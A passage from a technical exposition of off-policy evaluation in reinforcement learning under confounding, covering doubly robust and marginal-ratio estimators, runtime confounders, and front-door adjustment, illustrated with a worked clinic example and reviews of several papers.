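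Backward regression models the outcomes and does not use the doctors' probabilities. It estimates the Q-function, Q_t(h, a), which is the expected discounted reward from step t onwards if the decision-maker takes action a after history h and follows π from then on. The analyst works backwards, as with the g-formula, and first regresses the final reward on the history and action at the last step H to get Q̂_H. Averaging Q̂_H over the policy's action probabilities gives V̂_H(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) Q̂_H(h, a). The analyst then regresses R_{H−1} + γV̂_H on the history and action at step H − 1, averages again, and continues to the first step. The estimate is the mean of V̂_1 over the recorded starting states.

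In the clinic, the last regression gives 0.8 for treated patients who are mild at the second visit and 0.4 for severe ones. The regression for the first visit turns these into 0.76 for patients who start mild and 0.60 for those who start severe, and their average is 0.68. The estimate is stable because it uses no large weights, but any error in the regressions carries over into it. With a few severity levels the analyst can use simple averages, but with hundreds of laboratory values a regression must predict outcomes for combinations that rarely occur. Jiang and Li point out that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

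### Combining them

The doubly robust estimator starts from the regression and uses the weights to correct it. For each record, it computes

V̂_1(h_1) + Σ_t γ^(t−1) ρ̂_1:t [ R_t + γV̂_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) − Q̂_t(h_t, a_t) ]

with V̂_{H+1} = 0, and then averages over records. The bracket is the regression's error for that patient at that step. If the regressions are right, the brackets average to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, the weighted brackets average to the amount by which the regressions are off, with the sign reversed. Setting Q̂ to zero everywhere gives back importance weighting. Statisticians developed the method first, and Jiang and Li extended a version for single decisions to reinforcement learning.

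The algebra is short for one decision. Suppose the analyst has models b̂ and Q̂ that may both be wrong. For a patient in state s, the expected value of the expression above is

Σ_a π(a | s) Q̂(s, a) + Σ_a b(a | s) [π(a | s) / b̂(a | s)] [Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)]

Subtracting the true value, Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a), and collecting terms leaves

Σ_a π(a | s) × [b̂(a | s) − b(a | s)] / b̂(a | s) × [Q̂(s, a) − Q(s, a)]

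Each term is the relative error in the treatment model times the error in the outcome model, so it vanishes if either is zero.

The one-visit clinic illustrates this. If the treatment model omits severity and estimates everyone's chance of treatment as 0.5, but the outcome model is correct, the estimated value of treating everyone is the correct 0.60. If the outcome model omits severity and predicts 0.48 for every treated patient, but the treatment model is correct, the correction adds 0.12 and the estimate is again 0.60. If both models omit severity, the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 0.48, so double robustness does not protect against a confounder that both models omit.

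With several decisions, the error is a sum of such products. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, write it as

Σ_t γ^(t−1) E[ ρ̂_1:t−1 Σ_a π(a | h_t) × (b̂_t − b_t) / b̂_t × (Q̂_t − Q_t) ]

The weights accumulated before step t multiply the product at step t, so large weights amplify small modelling errors.

Because the bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, the models can be fitted with flexible methods that learn slowly. If each model's error shrinks like n^(−1/4) in the number of records n, the product shrinks like n^(−1/2), the same rate as ordinary sampling error. With 10,000 records, two errors of about 0.1 would leave a bias of about 0.01. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that rates of this order are enough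 for an estimator to achieve the smallest possible asymptotic error.

Their proof uses cross-fitting. The analyst splits the records into, say, five parts, fits both models on four of them, evaluates the formula on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for evaluation. Without the split, a flexible regression could memorise the recorded outcomes, and its errors on those records would be too close to zero for the correction to use. Jiang and Li add that, for the same reason, an analyst who derived the target policy from data needs to evaluate it on other records.

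### The smallest possible error

The efficiency bound is a floor on the error of any estimator that works for every data distribution the assumptions allow. In large samples, n times the mean squared error cannot fall below it. For histories of any form, the bound is

Var[V_1(h_1)] + Σ_t γ^(2(t−1)) E[ ρ_1:t² Var(R_t + γV_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) ]

The first term comes from differences between patients at the start, and the others come from randomness in later rewards and states, multiplied by the squared weights. The formula already uses the true Q-function, so better regression cannot lower the bound. A doubly robust estimator reaches the bound when both models converge fast enough. Regression alone reaches it if the Q-function has a known form with finitely many parameters, as in the clinic, but Kallus and Uehara note that it may not in general.

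The bound depends on what the analyst assumes. In the clinic, current severity is a Markov state, and using this fact lowers the bound considerably. For always treating, with the doctors' probabilities known, the large-sample formulas give these standard errors for 1,000 patients:

| Method | Largest weight | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 25 | 0.100 |
| Importance weighting, divided by the sum of weights | 25 | 0.050 |
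| Doubly robust, whole history | 25 | 0.048 |
| Doubly robust, Markov state | 5.8 | 0.028 |
| A trial that treats all 1,000 patients twice | 1 | 0.015 |

Dividing by the sum of the weights works nearly as well here as the doubly robust correction, because the clinic has one outcome and few kinds of patient. The remaining gap to the trial arises because the doctors rarely followed the policy being evaluated.

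### Weights that grow with the number of steps

Each visit at which a mild patient receives treatment multiplies the weight by 5. After ten such visits, the weight is 5^10, or about 9.8 million. Weights this large are rare, but they dominate the variance. If the clinic's pattern continued for ten visits, the average squared weight for always treating would be about 2.6 million. By the usual rule of thumb, which divides the number of records by this average, a million recorded histories would provide less information than one patient who followed the policy.

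The doubly robust correction does not solve this problem. If recovery after the tenth visit is the only reward, the efficiency bound for unrestricted histories implies a standard error of 0.66 with a million patients, although the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1. Earlier work had found that the error of particular estimators grows exponentially. Kallus and Uehara show that this growth is generally a property of the problem itself when the analyst assumes nothing about how the past affects the future.

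Analysts sometimes cap or discard extreme weights, but the estimate then depends on the cutoff. Li, Resa and Zubizarreta (2025), in *Adaptive Orthogonalization for Stable Estimation of the Effects of Time-Varying Treatments*, compute weights without dividing by estimated probabilities. They first regress each recorded covariate on its own past and keep the residuals, which represent the new information at each time. They then find the minimum-variance non-negative weights that balance these residuals, so that the weighted patients resemble the whole population under the treatment sequence in question. In their simulations, this method was about as precise as backward regression and more robust to wrong models. It requires the extra assumption that the outcome is mostly a sum of contributions from the covariates at each time, plus a remainder that the weights must also control.

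The Markov property offers a more radical solution. When it holds, the analyst does not need to know how unusual a patient's whole treatment history was. It is enough to know how much more often the target policy would produce the patient's current state and action:

μ_t(s, a) = p_π,t(s, a) / p_b,t(s, a)

Here p_π,t and p_b,t are the probabilities of being in state s and taking action a at step t under the two policies. In the two-visit clinic, 70% of patients would be mild and treated at the second visit if the policy were to always treat, compared with 12% in the records. The ratio is 0.70 / 0.12 = 5.8, whereas some of these patients have a history weight of 25. At the tenth visit the ratio is 6.5, compared with a history weight of 9.8 million.

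The ratio stays small because it averages over all the paths that lead to the same state. Some, but not all, mild patients at visit ten have received every treatment, but under the Markov property they all have the same prospects from then on, so all of them are informative. Kallus and Uehara replace the accumulated weights in the doubly robust formula with μ_t and show that the efficiency bound then generally grows only polynomially with the number of steps. For ten visits and 1,000 patients, the clinic's standard error would be about 0.03.

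For processes without a fixed end, the product of action ratios may have infinite variance. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, instead compare the long-run share of time that each policy spends in each state. The target policy's share is unknown because nobody has run that policy, but it has to satisfy a balance condition. Let w(s) be the ratio of the two long-run shares. For every function f of the next state,

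E_b[ ( w(s) π(a | s) / b(a | s) − w(s') ) f(s') ] = 0

The condition means that, under the target policy, the flow into each state equals the share of time spent there. The analyst chooses the function w that minimizes the largest violation over a class of test functions f. For the policy of always treating in the clinic, w is 1.30 for mild and 0.46 for severe. The records are enough for this search because the target policy enters only through π(a | s), which is known.

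A discounted version of the ratio gives more weight to early steps. *Statistically Efficient Advantage Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning in Infinite Horizons* (2022) defines the numerator as (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^(t−1) times the probability of the state and action t steps ahead, and divides by their long-run frequency in the data. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) corrects for modelling errors in such ratios by combining them with a value estimate, so that the result is still correct if only one of the two is wrong.

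These methods still need overlap, now between the states and actions that the two policies reach. The long-run versions also need a process whose rules do not change over time. All of these methods require the chosen state to be Markov. If severity at the first visit lowered recovery directly by 0.2, the true value of always treating would be 0.58, but ratios based on second-visit severity alone would give 0.586. This bias is small only because the omitted dependence is mild, and more records would not remove it.

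### A confounder that the new policy may not use

A new policy often has less information than the records contain. A hospital may allow researchers to analyse patients' socioeconomic data but forbid a decision tool to use them. Lenders and child welfare agencies face similar limits, and some measurements arrive too late for the decision. Kim and colleagues call a recorded variable a runtime confounder if past decisions depended on it but the new policy cannot use it.

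Deleting the variable from the data can make the estimate wrong, even though the policy will never use it. In the one-visit clinic, deleting it would bring back the false value of 0.48 for treating everybody.

The correct weight uses different information in its two parts. Write x_t for the part of the history that the new policy may use and h_t for the whole history:

ρ_1:t = Π_{k≤t} π(a_k | x_k) / b(a_k | h_k)

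The numerator uses only the reduced information because it describes how the new policy would act, but the denominator describes how the doctors did act and must account for everything that guided them. In the clinic, giving treated mild patients weight 5 and treated severe patients weight 1.25 gives the correct value of 0.60.

The Q-function is likewise a regression on the whole history, but the analyst averages it over π(a | x), the action probabilities of a policy that sees only the reduced information. The result goes into the usual doubly robust formula with cross-fitting. For a fixed policy, Kim and colleagues prove that the estimate is asymptotically normal, has a valid confidence interval and reaches the efficiency bound. The theorem requires sequential ignorability given the full records. It also requires every action to have probability at least η > 0 after every history, which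 is stronger than positivity for the target policy alone.

The analyst can also use the estimator to choose a policy, by searching a class of permitted policies for the one with the highest estimated value. The chosen policy's shortfall against the best policy that could use all the information has two parts. The first is the value lost by withholding the variable, which more data cannot reduce. The second comes from estimation and shrinks like 1/√n, but its constant includes a sum of terms η^(−t). With η = 0.2 and ten steps, the last of these terms is again about 9.8 million, so the guarantee is weak for long sequences.

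Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 variables available to the new policy and three withheld from it, whose values persisted strongly from step to step. They compared it with a doubly robust method that discarded the withheld variables and with one that could use them in its policy. When the withheld variables did not affect past actions, the new method and the one that discarded them performed similarly, although in some settings their 95% intervals covered the true value less than 95% of the time. As confounding grew, the method that discarded the variables learned worse policies, and its intervals missed the true value far too often. The new method's results stayed close to those of the method with full information. The main experiments used 8,000 histories of five steps, and runs with two to ten steps and up to 32,000 histories gave similar results. All the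 experiments bounded the policies' coefficients, which kept the policies close to recorded practice and the weights moderate.

### What the missing variable costs

Evaluating a policy can require a variable that the policy itself does not need. In the clinic, severity confounds the records, but treatment raises recovery by 0.20 for everybody, so the best policy treats all patients whether or not it can use severity. Suppose instead that treatment raised recovery by 0.30 in severe patients and lowered it by 0.10 in mild ones. Treating everybody would then have a value of 0.50 and treating only severe patients 0.55, so the best achievable value would be 0.05 lower if the policy could not use severity.

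Because the records contain the withheld variables, an analyst can estimate how much value a policy loses without them. Kim and colleagues use half of the data to learn the best policy with the variables and the best policy without them. They use the other half to estimate the difference in value between the two policies, with a confidence interval. An organisation can compare this difference with the price of collecting a variable for use at decision time, and can use the same procedure to choose among several variables under a budget.

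The interval is for the difference in value between the two learned policies. For it to apply to the best possible policies, each learned policy's shortfall from its optimum must shrink faster than 1/√n, which the paper's bound does not guarantee. The test can also fail when the variable is worthless, which is the hypothesis it is meant to test. In the original clinic, both learned policies would treat everyone and their estimated values could be equal, so the difference would have no variance on which to base a test. Kim and colleagues exclude this case by assumption.

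Their second experiment used a simulator of Alzheimer's disease with eight treatments, five time points, and 20,000 patients each for learning and evaluation. The new policy could not use a cognitive score called MMSE, the disease subtype or four biomarkers. Leaving these variables out of the analysis as well hardly affected the quality of the learned policies. But giving the policy access to subtype raised its value by 6.05 on average (95% interval 5.58 to 6.53), in the units of another cognitive test. Access to MMSE and the biomarkers added no measurable value.

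The simulated doctors based their choices partly on MMSE, which could therefore cause bias but had no value for decisions. They did not use subtype, which was valuable for decisions. The test often missed a real gain, even with 20,000 patients for evaluation. Even when subtype was free, the procedure chose it in only 58.7% of 92 repetitions and kept the restricted policy in 40.2%.

### Adding new episodes to an old log

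Wang and colleagues study a learner that has a confounded log and can also try policies in new episodes. The log contains a variable u that satisfies the back-door criterion in each state, but the learner cannot observe u in the new episodes. Their algorithm, deconfounded optimistic value iteration, is designed to learn a good policy from fewer new episodes than it would need without the log.

The algorithm uses the Bellman equation with adjusted rewards and transitions:

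Q_h(s, a) = Σ_u P(u | s) E[r | s, a, u] + Σ_s' P(s' | s, do(a)) V_{h+1}(s')

where h now numbers the steps of an episode and P(s' | s, do(a)) comes from the back-door adjustment for u. The preprint of 2020 required u to block the back-door paths to the next state only. The published version adds the paths to the reward, which the first term of the equation needs.

To handle large state spaces, Wang and colleagues assume a linear model. A known list of d features, φ(s, a, u), determines the expected reward φ(s, a, u)·θ and the transition probabilities φ(s, a, u)·μ(s'), where θ and μ are unknown. They then average the features over the confounder:

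ψ(s, a) = Σ_u P(u | s) φ(s, a, u)

In the log, the expected value of r + V(s') given s, a and u is φ(s, a, u)·ω, where ω = θ + Σ_s' μ(s') V(s'). In a new episode, the learner chooses its action without seeing u, so u still has the distribution P(u | s) after the choice. The expected value of r + V(s') is then the average of φ(s, a, u)·ω over that distribution, which is ψ(s, a)·ω. The coefficients ω are the same for both because u enters only through the features. A single least-squares regression can therefore combine the two sources, with φ as the features for logged steps and ψ for new ones, as Wang and colleagues explain in the preprint.

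In the one-visit clinic, the features could be four indicators, one for each combination of treatment and severity, and the coefficients would be the four recovery rates. A logged patient who had a mild case and was treated gives information only about the rate of 0.8. A newly treated patient of unknown severity gives information about the average, ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.60. Both kinds of patient help to estimate the same coefficients. Applying ψ to the logged patients as well would reproduce the false rate of 0.48.

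The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action and then picks the action with the highest total. The bonus is large where the log and the earlier episodes contain little information, which encourages the learner to explore there. Wang and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost over K new episodes compared with always using the best policy that does not observe u. With high probability and up to logarithmic factors, regret for episodes of H steps is at most a constant times

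Δ √(d³ H⁴ K)

Without the factor Δ, this is a standard rate for learning from new episodes alone. Δ measures how much information the new episodes add to the log:

Δ = (1 / √(dH²)) Σ_h √( log det Λ_h(end) − log det Λ_h(start) )

The matrix Λ_h(start) is the sum of φφᵀ over the logged steps plus a small constant matrix, and Λ_h(end) adds ψψᵀ for the new steps. If the log already covers every direction in feature space well, the two determinants are close and Δ is small. Suppose there are ten features, both sources cover them evenly, and the learner runs 1,000 new episodes. Then Δ is about 2.1 without a log, 0.31 with 10,000 logged episodes and 0.03 with a million. If n grows in proportion to K², Δ falls like n^(−1/4). The paper gives n^(−1/2), which does not follow from its formula. A log that covers only a few directions may not improve the rate.

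Earlier work by Zhang and Bareinboim allowed confounders that the log does not record, and used the log only to bound the transition probabilities. Their algorithm's regret eventually matches that of learning without a log. Wang and colleagues obtain a lasting improvement because they assume enough to identify the transition probabilities exactly. They also extend their algorithm to logs that record a mediator instead of the confounder.

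The most demanding assumption is that the learner knows ψ, or equivalently has P(u | s) in addition to φ. One could estimate P(u | s) from the log, but the theorem does not cover the resulting error. If the clinic's analyst believed 40% of patients were severe instead of 50%, the predicted value of treatment would be 0.64. A longer log would make this worse, because it would fix the four coefficients more firmly and outweigh the new episodes that contradict the prediction.

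The original features φ must also be right. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying bounds for linear models to arbitrary features from a neural network can produce misleading confidence. He suggests fitting the value functions on part of the data, then checking on the rest whether the errors in the Bellman equation grow with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues report no simulations, so the evidence for their algorithm is the theorem and its assumptions.

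### A neural-network method with a weaker basis

Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, add a back-door adjustment to soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control. In soft actor-critic, one neural network chooses actions, another estimates their Q-values, and a bonus rewards randomness in the choice. The new version, DoSAC, does not require anyone to record or know the confounder. In its causal model, hidden variables influence successive actions, and past actions influence the current state, which creates a back-door path from the state to the current action. DoSAC adjusts for the previous state and action:

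π(a | do(s)) = Σ_past P(past) P(a | s, past)

This adjusts π(a | do(s)), the effect of the state on the choice of action, whereas the policy value in the Bellman equation depends on the effect of the action on the reward and next state. The Q-network still learns from unadjusted recorded transitions, so a variable that affected both the action and the next state would bias its estimates.

The sampling procedure also departs from the formula. The formula averages over P(past), the overall distribution of previous states and actions. DoSAC instead trains a network to guess the past from the current state and draws from P(past | s). By the law of total probability,

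Σ_past P(past | s) P(a | s, past) = P(a | s)

This is the ordinary, unadjusted policy. If both networks were perfectly accurate, the adjustment would disappear. The clinic's false rate of 0.48 came from the same kind of mistake.

Vo and colleagues prove that a policy update improves the objective when the Q-values are held fixed, and that DoSAC reduces to soft actor-critic when there is no confounding. Neither result shows that the Q-values converge to the right quantities, and the paper gives no regret bound like that of Wang and colleagues or confidence intervals like those of Kim and colleagues.

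In the experiments, agents learned to control simulated walking robots and a lunar lander while the researchers added random noise to every action. DoSAC had the highest average return on all four tasks, both with and without noise during testing. In noise-free tests, it scored 2,361 on a humanoid robot, compared with 1,079 for soft actor-critic and 1,217 for the next-best method. When the tests included noise, its lead on two tasks was well within the standard errors.

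But the added noise disturbed the movement independently of the state and the agent's chosen action, so it was not a confounder. DoSAC also did much better than soft actor-critic without noise in training or testing, with 3,630 against 2,285 on the humanoid and 2,272 against 944 on a two-legged walker. The second lemma implies that the two methods should coincide in that case. At least part of the gains must therefore come from something other than removing confounding, such as the additional network or the extra randomness it brings to the policy.

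## Using a mediator when the confounder is unrecorded

Back-door adjustment is impossible if nobody recorded the confounder or anything that could stand in for it. An analyst can then sometimes use a mediator, a variable through which the action affects the outcome. Judea Pearl proposed this method, called front-door adjustment, in 1995 and illustrated it with smoking and lung cancer. A genetic predisposition might make people more likely to smoke and also more likely to develop cancer. But if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the predisposition does not affect the tar, then measurements of tar are enough to recover the effect of smoking.

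### Two adjustments in a row

In the one-visit clinic, suppose severity U is again missing from the records, and the doctors again treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. This time A = 1 means that the doctor prescribes a drug and M = 1 means that the patient actually receives it. The pharmacy is unreliable. It supplies 90% of patients who have a prescription and, by mistake, 10% of those who don't, regardless of severity. Recovery has probability 0.6 + 0.25M − 0.4U. In 1,000 patients the expected counts are these:

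| | Received the drug | Of whom recover | Did not receive it | Of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 450 | 53% | 50 | 28% |
| No prescription | 50 | 77% | 450 | 52% |

The recovery rate would be 0.625 if the doctors prescribed to everybody and 0.425 if they prescribed to nobody. The raw recovery rates are 0.505 with a prescription and 0.545 without one, which makes prescribing look harmful.

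M meets the front-door criterion if three conditions hold:

- Full mediation: every directed path from A to Y passes through M.
- Clean first link: no back-door path from A to M is open.
- Clean second link: A blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The path M ← A ← U → Y is a back-door path from M to Y, but holding A fixed blocks it. The analyst can therefore find the effect of receiving the drug by back-door adjustment, with the prescription as the adjustment variable. The effect of the prescription on receiving the drug needs no adjustment at all. Full mediation lets the analyst join the two:

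P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | do(a)) P(y | do(m)) (full mediation, with both links clean)

P(m | do(a)) = P(m | a) (clean first link)

P(y | do(m)) = Σ_a' P(y | m, a') P(a') (clean second link)

Substituting the last two lines into the first gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a' P(y | m, a') P(a')

In the formula, the policy under evaluation sets a, while a' runs over the actions the doctors took. In the clinic, the inner sum is 0.5 × 0.53 + 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.65 for patients who receive the drug and 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.40 for those who do not. Prescribing to everybody gives 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.625, and prescribing to nobody gives 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.425. Both figures are correct, although the calculation does not use severity.

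Writing the hidden variable back into the inner sum shows why this works:

Σ_a' P(a') P(y | m, a') = Σ_a' P(a') Σ_u P(u | a') P(y | m, u) = Σ_u P(u) P(y | m, u)

The first equality uses two facts about the clinic. Given the prescription, whether the pharmacy supplies the drug is independent of severity, so P(u | m, a') = P(u | a'). Given severity and whether the patient received the drug, recovery does not depend on the prescription. The doctors' choices therefore serve as a rough measure of severity. Patients with a prescription are mostly severe cases and patients without one are mostly mild, so averaging over the two groups, weighted by their shares of the population, restores the population's mix of severity.

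Positivity takes a different form here, requiring that each mediator value the new policy can produce sometimes occur after every action the doctors took. Without the 50 patients who received the drug by mistake, the analyst would have no figure to replace the 77%.

### Chaining the formula over many steps

*Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends the formula to confounded Markov decision processes of any length, with a mediator M_t recorded at each step. The three conditions must hold within each step, given the state: M_t carries the whole effect of A_t on R_t and S_{t+1}, S_t blocks all back-door paths from A_t to M_t, and S_t and A_t together block all back-door paths from M_t to R_t and S_{t+1}. Confounding must also be memoryless.

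Under these assumptions the policy value equals

V(π) = Σ_t γ^(t−1) Σ r_t P(s_1) Π_{k≤t} [ Σ_a π(a | s_k) P(m_k | s_k, a) ] b(a'_k | s_k) P(s_{k+1}, r_k | s_k, a'_k, m_k)

where the inner sum runs over all histories of states, recorded actions a', mediators and rewards. Every factor except π comes from the distribution of the records. The analyst can estimate b(a' | s) without knowing how the doctors used the hidden variable.

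The proof works backwards from step t. Given the state S_t, the front-door formula expresses the expected reward under the policy's action in terms of the recorded variables. The analyst also needs the distribution of S_t under the policy, which the same formula derives from the distribution of S_{t−1}. Repeating this step leads back to the first state, whose distribution does not depend on the policy.

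Each of these applications uses the mix of hidden causes among recorded patients in state s. The proof needs memoryless confounding here to ensure that the mix is the same among patients whom the new policy would bring to state s. Suppose a clinic sees patients twice and U is now a lasting frailty, which half of them have. The doctors and the pharmacy behave as before at both visits. The recorded state at the second visit, S2, is whether the patient has a fever, which has probability 0.3 + 0.4U − 0.2M1. Recovery has probability 0.7 + 0.25M2 − 0.4U − 0.2S2. In the records, 69% of patients with a fever are frail. If the doctors always prescribed, fevers would be rarer and 81% of the patients who had one would be frail. The chained formula uses the recorded mix and gives values of 0.671 for always prescribing and 0.419 for never prescribing, while the true values are 0.661 and 0.429. The errors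 are small because frailty does not dominate in this example.

When the hidden variable depends only on the last few steps of the recorded history, Shi and colleagues add the states, actions, mediators and rewards of those steps to the current state, which makes the confounding memoryless again. They suggest testing whether the records have the Markov property and adding earlier steps to the state until they do. If the test still rejects the property after many additions, they recommend methods for partially observable processes instead.

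### A formula for the whole history

Another version of the formula allows a hidden cause that lasts from beginning to end. Sjölander and Bellocco derived it in 2013, and Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional*, give a proof and the first efficient estimators. For two steps and a fixed pair of actions it is

E[Y(a1, a2)] = Σ_m1,m2 P(m1 | a1) P(m2 | a1, a2, m1) Σ_a1',a2' P(a1') P(a2' | a1', m1) E[Y | a1', a2', m1, m2]

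The structure is the same as before, except that complete histories replace single actions and mediators. The hidden variable U may influence every action and the final outcome. But U must not influence the next mediator given the actions and mediators so far, and the actions must not further influence the outcome given U and all the mediators. In the clinic with lasting frailty, the analyst can apply this formula to the prescriptions, the drugs received and recovery, leaving out the fever, and get the correct values of 0.661 and 0.429.

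The theorem of Shi and colleagues allows hidden causes to affect the recorded state, but only if those causes are drawn afresh at each step. The longitudinal formula allows hidden causes that persist across steps, but every variable it uses from between the first action and the outcome must be a mediator that those causes do not affect. It also evaluates fixed sequences of actions. The formula cannot evaluate a policy of prescribing only to patients with a fever, because frailty affects the fever.

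*Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions* (2026) derives a longitudinal front-door formula for a series of doses in a different way. Its diagrams separate the dose a patient would have received from the dose the intervention sets. One factor in the formula is the distribution of the dose a patient would receive at time t after an intervention on all earlier doses. With a single time point, the formula reduces to Pearl's.

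### Estimating the value over long horizons

Shi and colleagues build two estimators from their theorem and then combine them. The direct estimator uses a Q-function that includes the mediator:

Q(m, a', s) = E[R + γV(S') | m, a', s]

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_m P(m | s, a) Σ_a' b(a' | s) Q(m, a', s)

The analyst first estimates P(m | s, a) and b(a' | s) by ordinary regression. Starting from a guess for V, the analyst regresses R + γV(S') on the mediator, action and state to get Q, then computes a new V from the second line. The analyst repeats these two steps until Q and V converge. The estimated policy value is the average of V over the recorded starting states.

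The other estimator weights the recorded rewards. Each weight is the product of two ratios. One is the discounted state ratio ω(s), as in the methods for fully recorded causes. The other concerns the mediator:

ρ(m, a', s) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(m | s, a) / P(m | s, a')

The estimate is the average of ω(S) ρ(M, A, S) R over all recorded steps, divided by 1 − γ. For the policy of prescribing to everyone in the one-visit clinic, patients with a prescription have weight 1. Patients without one have weight 9 if they received the drug and 1/9 if they did not, and the weighted recovery rate is 0.625. Ordinary importance weighting would discard all patients without a prescription, but front-door weighting needs them because they are mostly the mild cases that the other group lacks.

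The combined estimator starts from the direct one and adds three corrections. In each of them a bracket has mean zero when the relevant model is right:

- For the Q-function: ω(S) ρ(M, A, S) [ R + γV(S') − Q(M, A, S) ]
- For the mediator model: ω(S) π(A | S)/b(A | S) × Σ_a' b(a' | S) [ Q(M, a', S) − Σ_m P(m | S, A) Q(m, a', S) ]
- For the model of past actions: ω(S) Σ_m,a π(a | S) P(m | S, a) [ Q(m, A, S) − Σ_a' b(a' | S) Q(m, a', S) ]

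The analyst averages each expression over the recorded steps and divides the average by 1 − γ. If the Q-function in the one-visit clinic wrongly predicted 0.5 for every patient, the direct estimate would be 0.5, the first correction would add 0.125, and the other two would add nothing, giving a total of 0.625.

This estimator is doubly robust in a limited sense. It is consistent if the mediator model is right and either the state ratio is right or the Q-function and the model of past actions are both right. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of states is stable over time and that the probabilities of actions and mediators stay clear of zero. If all the models converge faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the number of histories, the estimator is asymptotically normal and reaches the efficiency bound. The 95% confidence interval is then the estimate ± 1.96 σ̂/√N, where σ̂ is the standard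 deviation of the estimates from single histories. Longer histories reduce only part of the variance. The rest comes from differences between starting states and shrinks only with more histories.

### Simulations and a ride-hailing company

Shi and colleagues compared their method with a standard doubly robust estimator that assumes sequential ignorability. In their simulations, the hidden variable takes one of two values with equal probability at every step and affects the action, the reward and the next state. The table gives the mean squared error for histories of 20 steps, converted from the logarithms in the paper.

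| Number of histories | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard doubly robust | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Front-door | 0.027 | 0.014 | 0.0072 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |

With sixteen times as many histories, the front-door estimator's error fell by a factor of 16, as expected from sampling noise alone. The standard estimator's error fell by a factor of less than 3 because its bias remained. Adding the mediator to the state did not fix the standard methods. The front-door intervals covered the true value close to 95% of the time. These 2022 simulations were built to satisfy the front-door conditions, so they test the estimator but not how often real mediators meet those conditions.

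The application uses one week of ride requests in one city from a large ride-hailing company. When a customer enters a destination, the platform may offer a coupon for 20% off. Staff intervene during storms, concerts and sports events, when passengers outnumber drivers, but the data do not record these events. The mediator is the discount the customer receives, which also depends on other promotions. The reward is what the customer pays, or zero if there is no ride.

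Shi and colleagues evaluated two policies for regions with more drivers than requests. One gives every customer a coupon with probability 0.5. The other is targeted, giving coupons to 70% of customers where the surplus of drivers is extreme and to 30% elsewhere. In a simulator fitted to the data, the targeted policy was better by 0.17, and the front-door estimator was the most accurate of the four methods tested. On the real data, the estimated advantage of the targeted policy was 0.63, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 1.23. The standard estimator gave −0.96, with an interval from −2.07 to 0.14.

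Shi and colleagues had expected targeting to help, and they take the positive result as support for their method. The support is weak because the interval nearly reaches zero, no experiment measured the true difference, and the simulator's figure of 0.17 is much smaller. Full mediation is plausible, since customers see only the final discount and don't know which promotion produced it. The clean links are easier to doubt. If staff also adjust the other promotions during a storm, the storm affects the final discount by a route that bypasses the coupon, and the formula no longer applies.

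### Estimators for the longitudinal formula

A direct use of the longitudinal formula requires the probability distribution of the mediator, which is hard to estimate when the mediator consists of several laboratory values. Breum and colleagues avoid this with Bayes' theorem. For one step,

P(m | a) / P(m | a') = [ P(a | m) / P(a) ] × [ P(a') / P(a' | m) ]

so the analyst only has to predict a yes-or-no action from the mediator. In the clinic, 90% of the patients who received the drug had a prescription, and the ratio is (0.9/0.5) × (0.5/0.1) = 9, as before.

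They propose two estimators. The one-step estimator adds correction terms to an initial estimate, much as Shi and colleagues do. Targeted minimum loss-based estimation instead adjusts the fitted models until the corrections average to zero, which keeps an estimated probability between 0 and 1. Both estimators are consistent if the action model is right and either the mediator model or the outcome model is also right. If the mediator is modelled directly, they are also consistent when the mediator model and the intermediate regressions are right. Unlike the method for long horizons, these estimators can therefore remain consistent when the mediator model is wrong.

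For each of four sample sizes from 500 to 4,000, Breum and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with two time points. Both estimators were nearly unbiased as long as one sufficient group of models was right. When all the models were wrong, the coverage of the estimators' 95% intervals fell towards zero as the sample grew. The targeted estimator had the smaller mean squared error.

They also reanalysed a trial that assigned 640 infants to eat or avoid peanuts until the age of five. Families did not always comply, and nobody recorded why. The action was eating more than 3 grams of peanut a week, as reported by the family, and the mediators were three kinds of peanut-specific antibody at 12, 30 and 60 months. The estimated risk of peanut allergy was 7.8 percentage points lower with high consumption throughout than with low consumption (95% interval 5.3 to 10.2). Breum and colleagues worry that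 the antibodies may not capture the whole immune response, and that peanut in the household could affect both the antibodies and the allergy. Because the trial assigned diets at random, a comparison of its two arms could have checked the front-door estimate, but they did not report one.

Their estimators handle only actions with two options, and they found no earlier applications of the longitudinal criterion. There is therefore very little evidence yet about how the method performs in practice.

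### Learning a policy with a mediator

The front-door version of deconfounded optimistic value iteration, the algorithm that combines a confounded log with new episodes, divides each step into two halves. Wang and colleagues define a value for the moment after the mediator appears and before the next state does:

V_{h+1/2}(s, m) = Σ_s' P(s' | s, do(m)) V_{h+1}(s')

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + Σ_m P(m | s, a) V_{h+1/2}(s, m)

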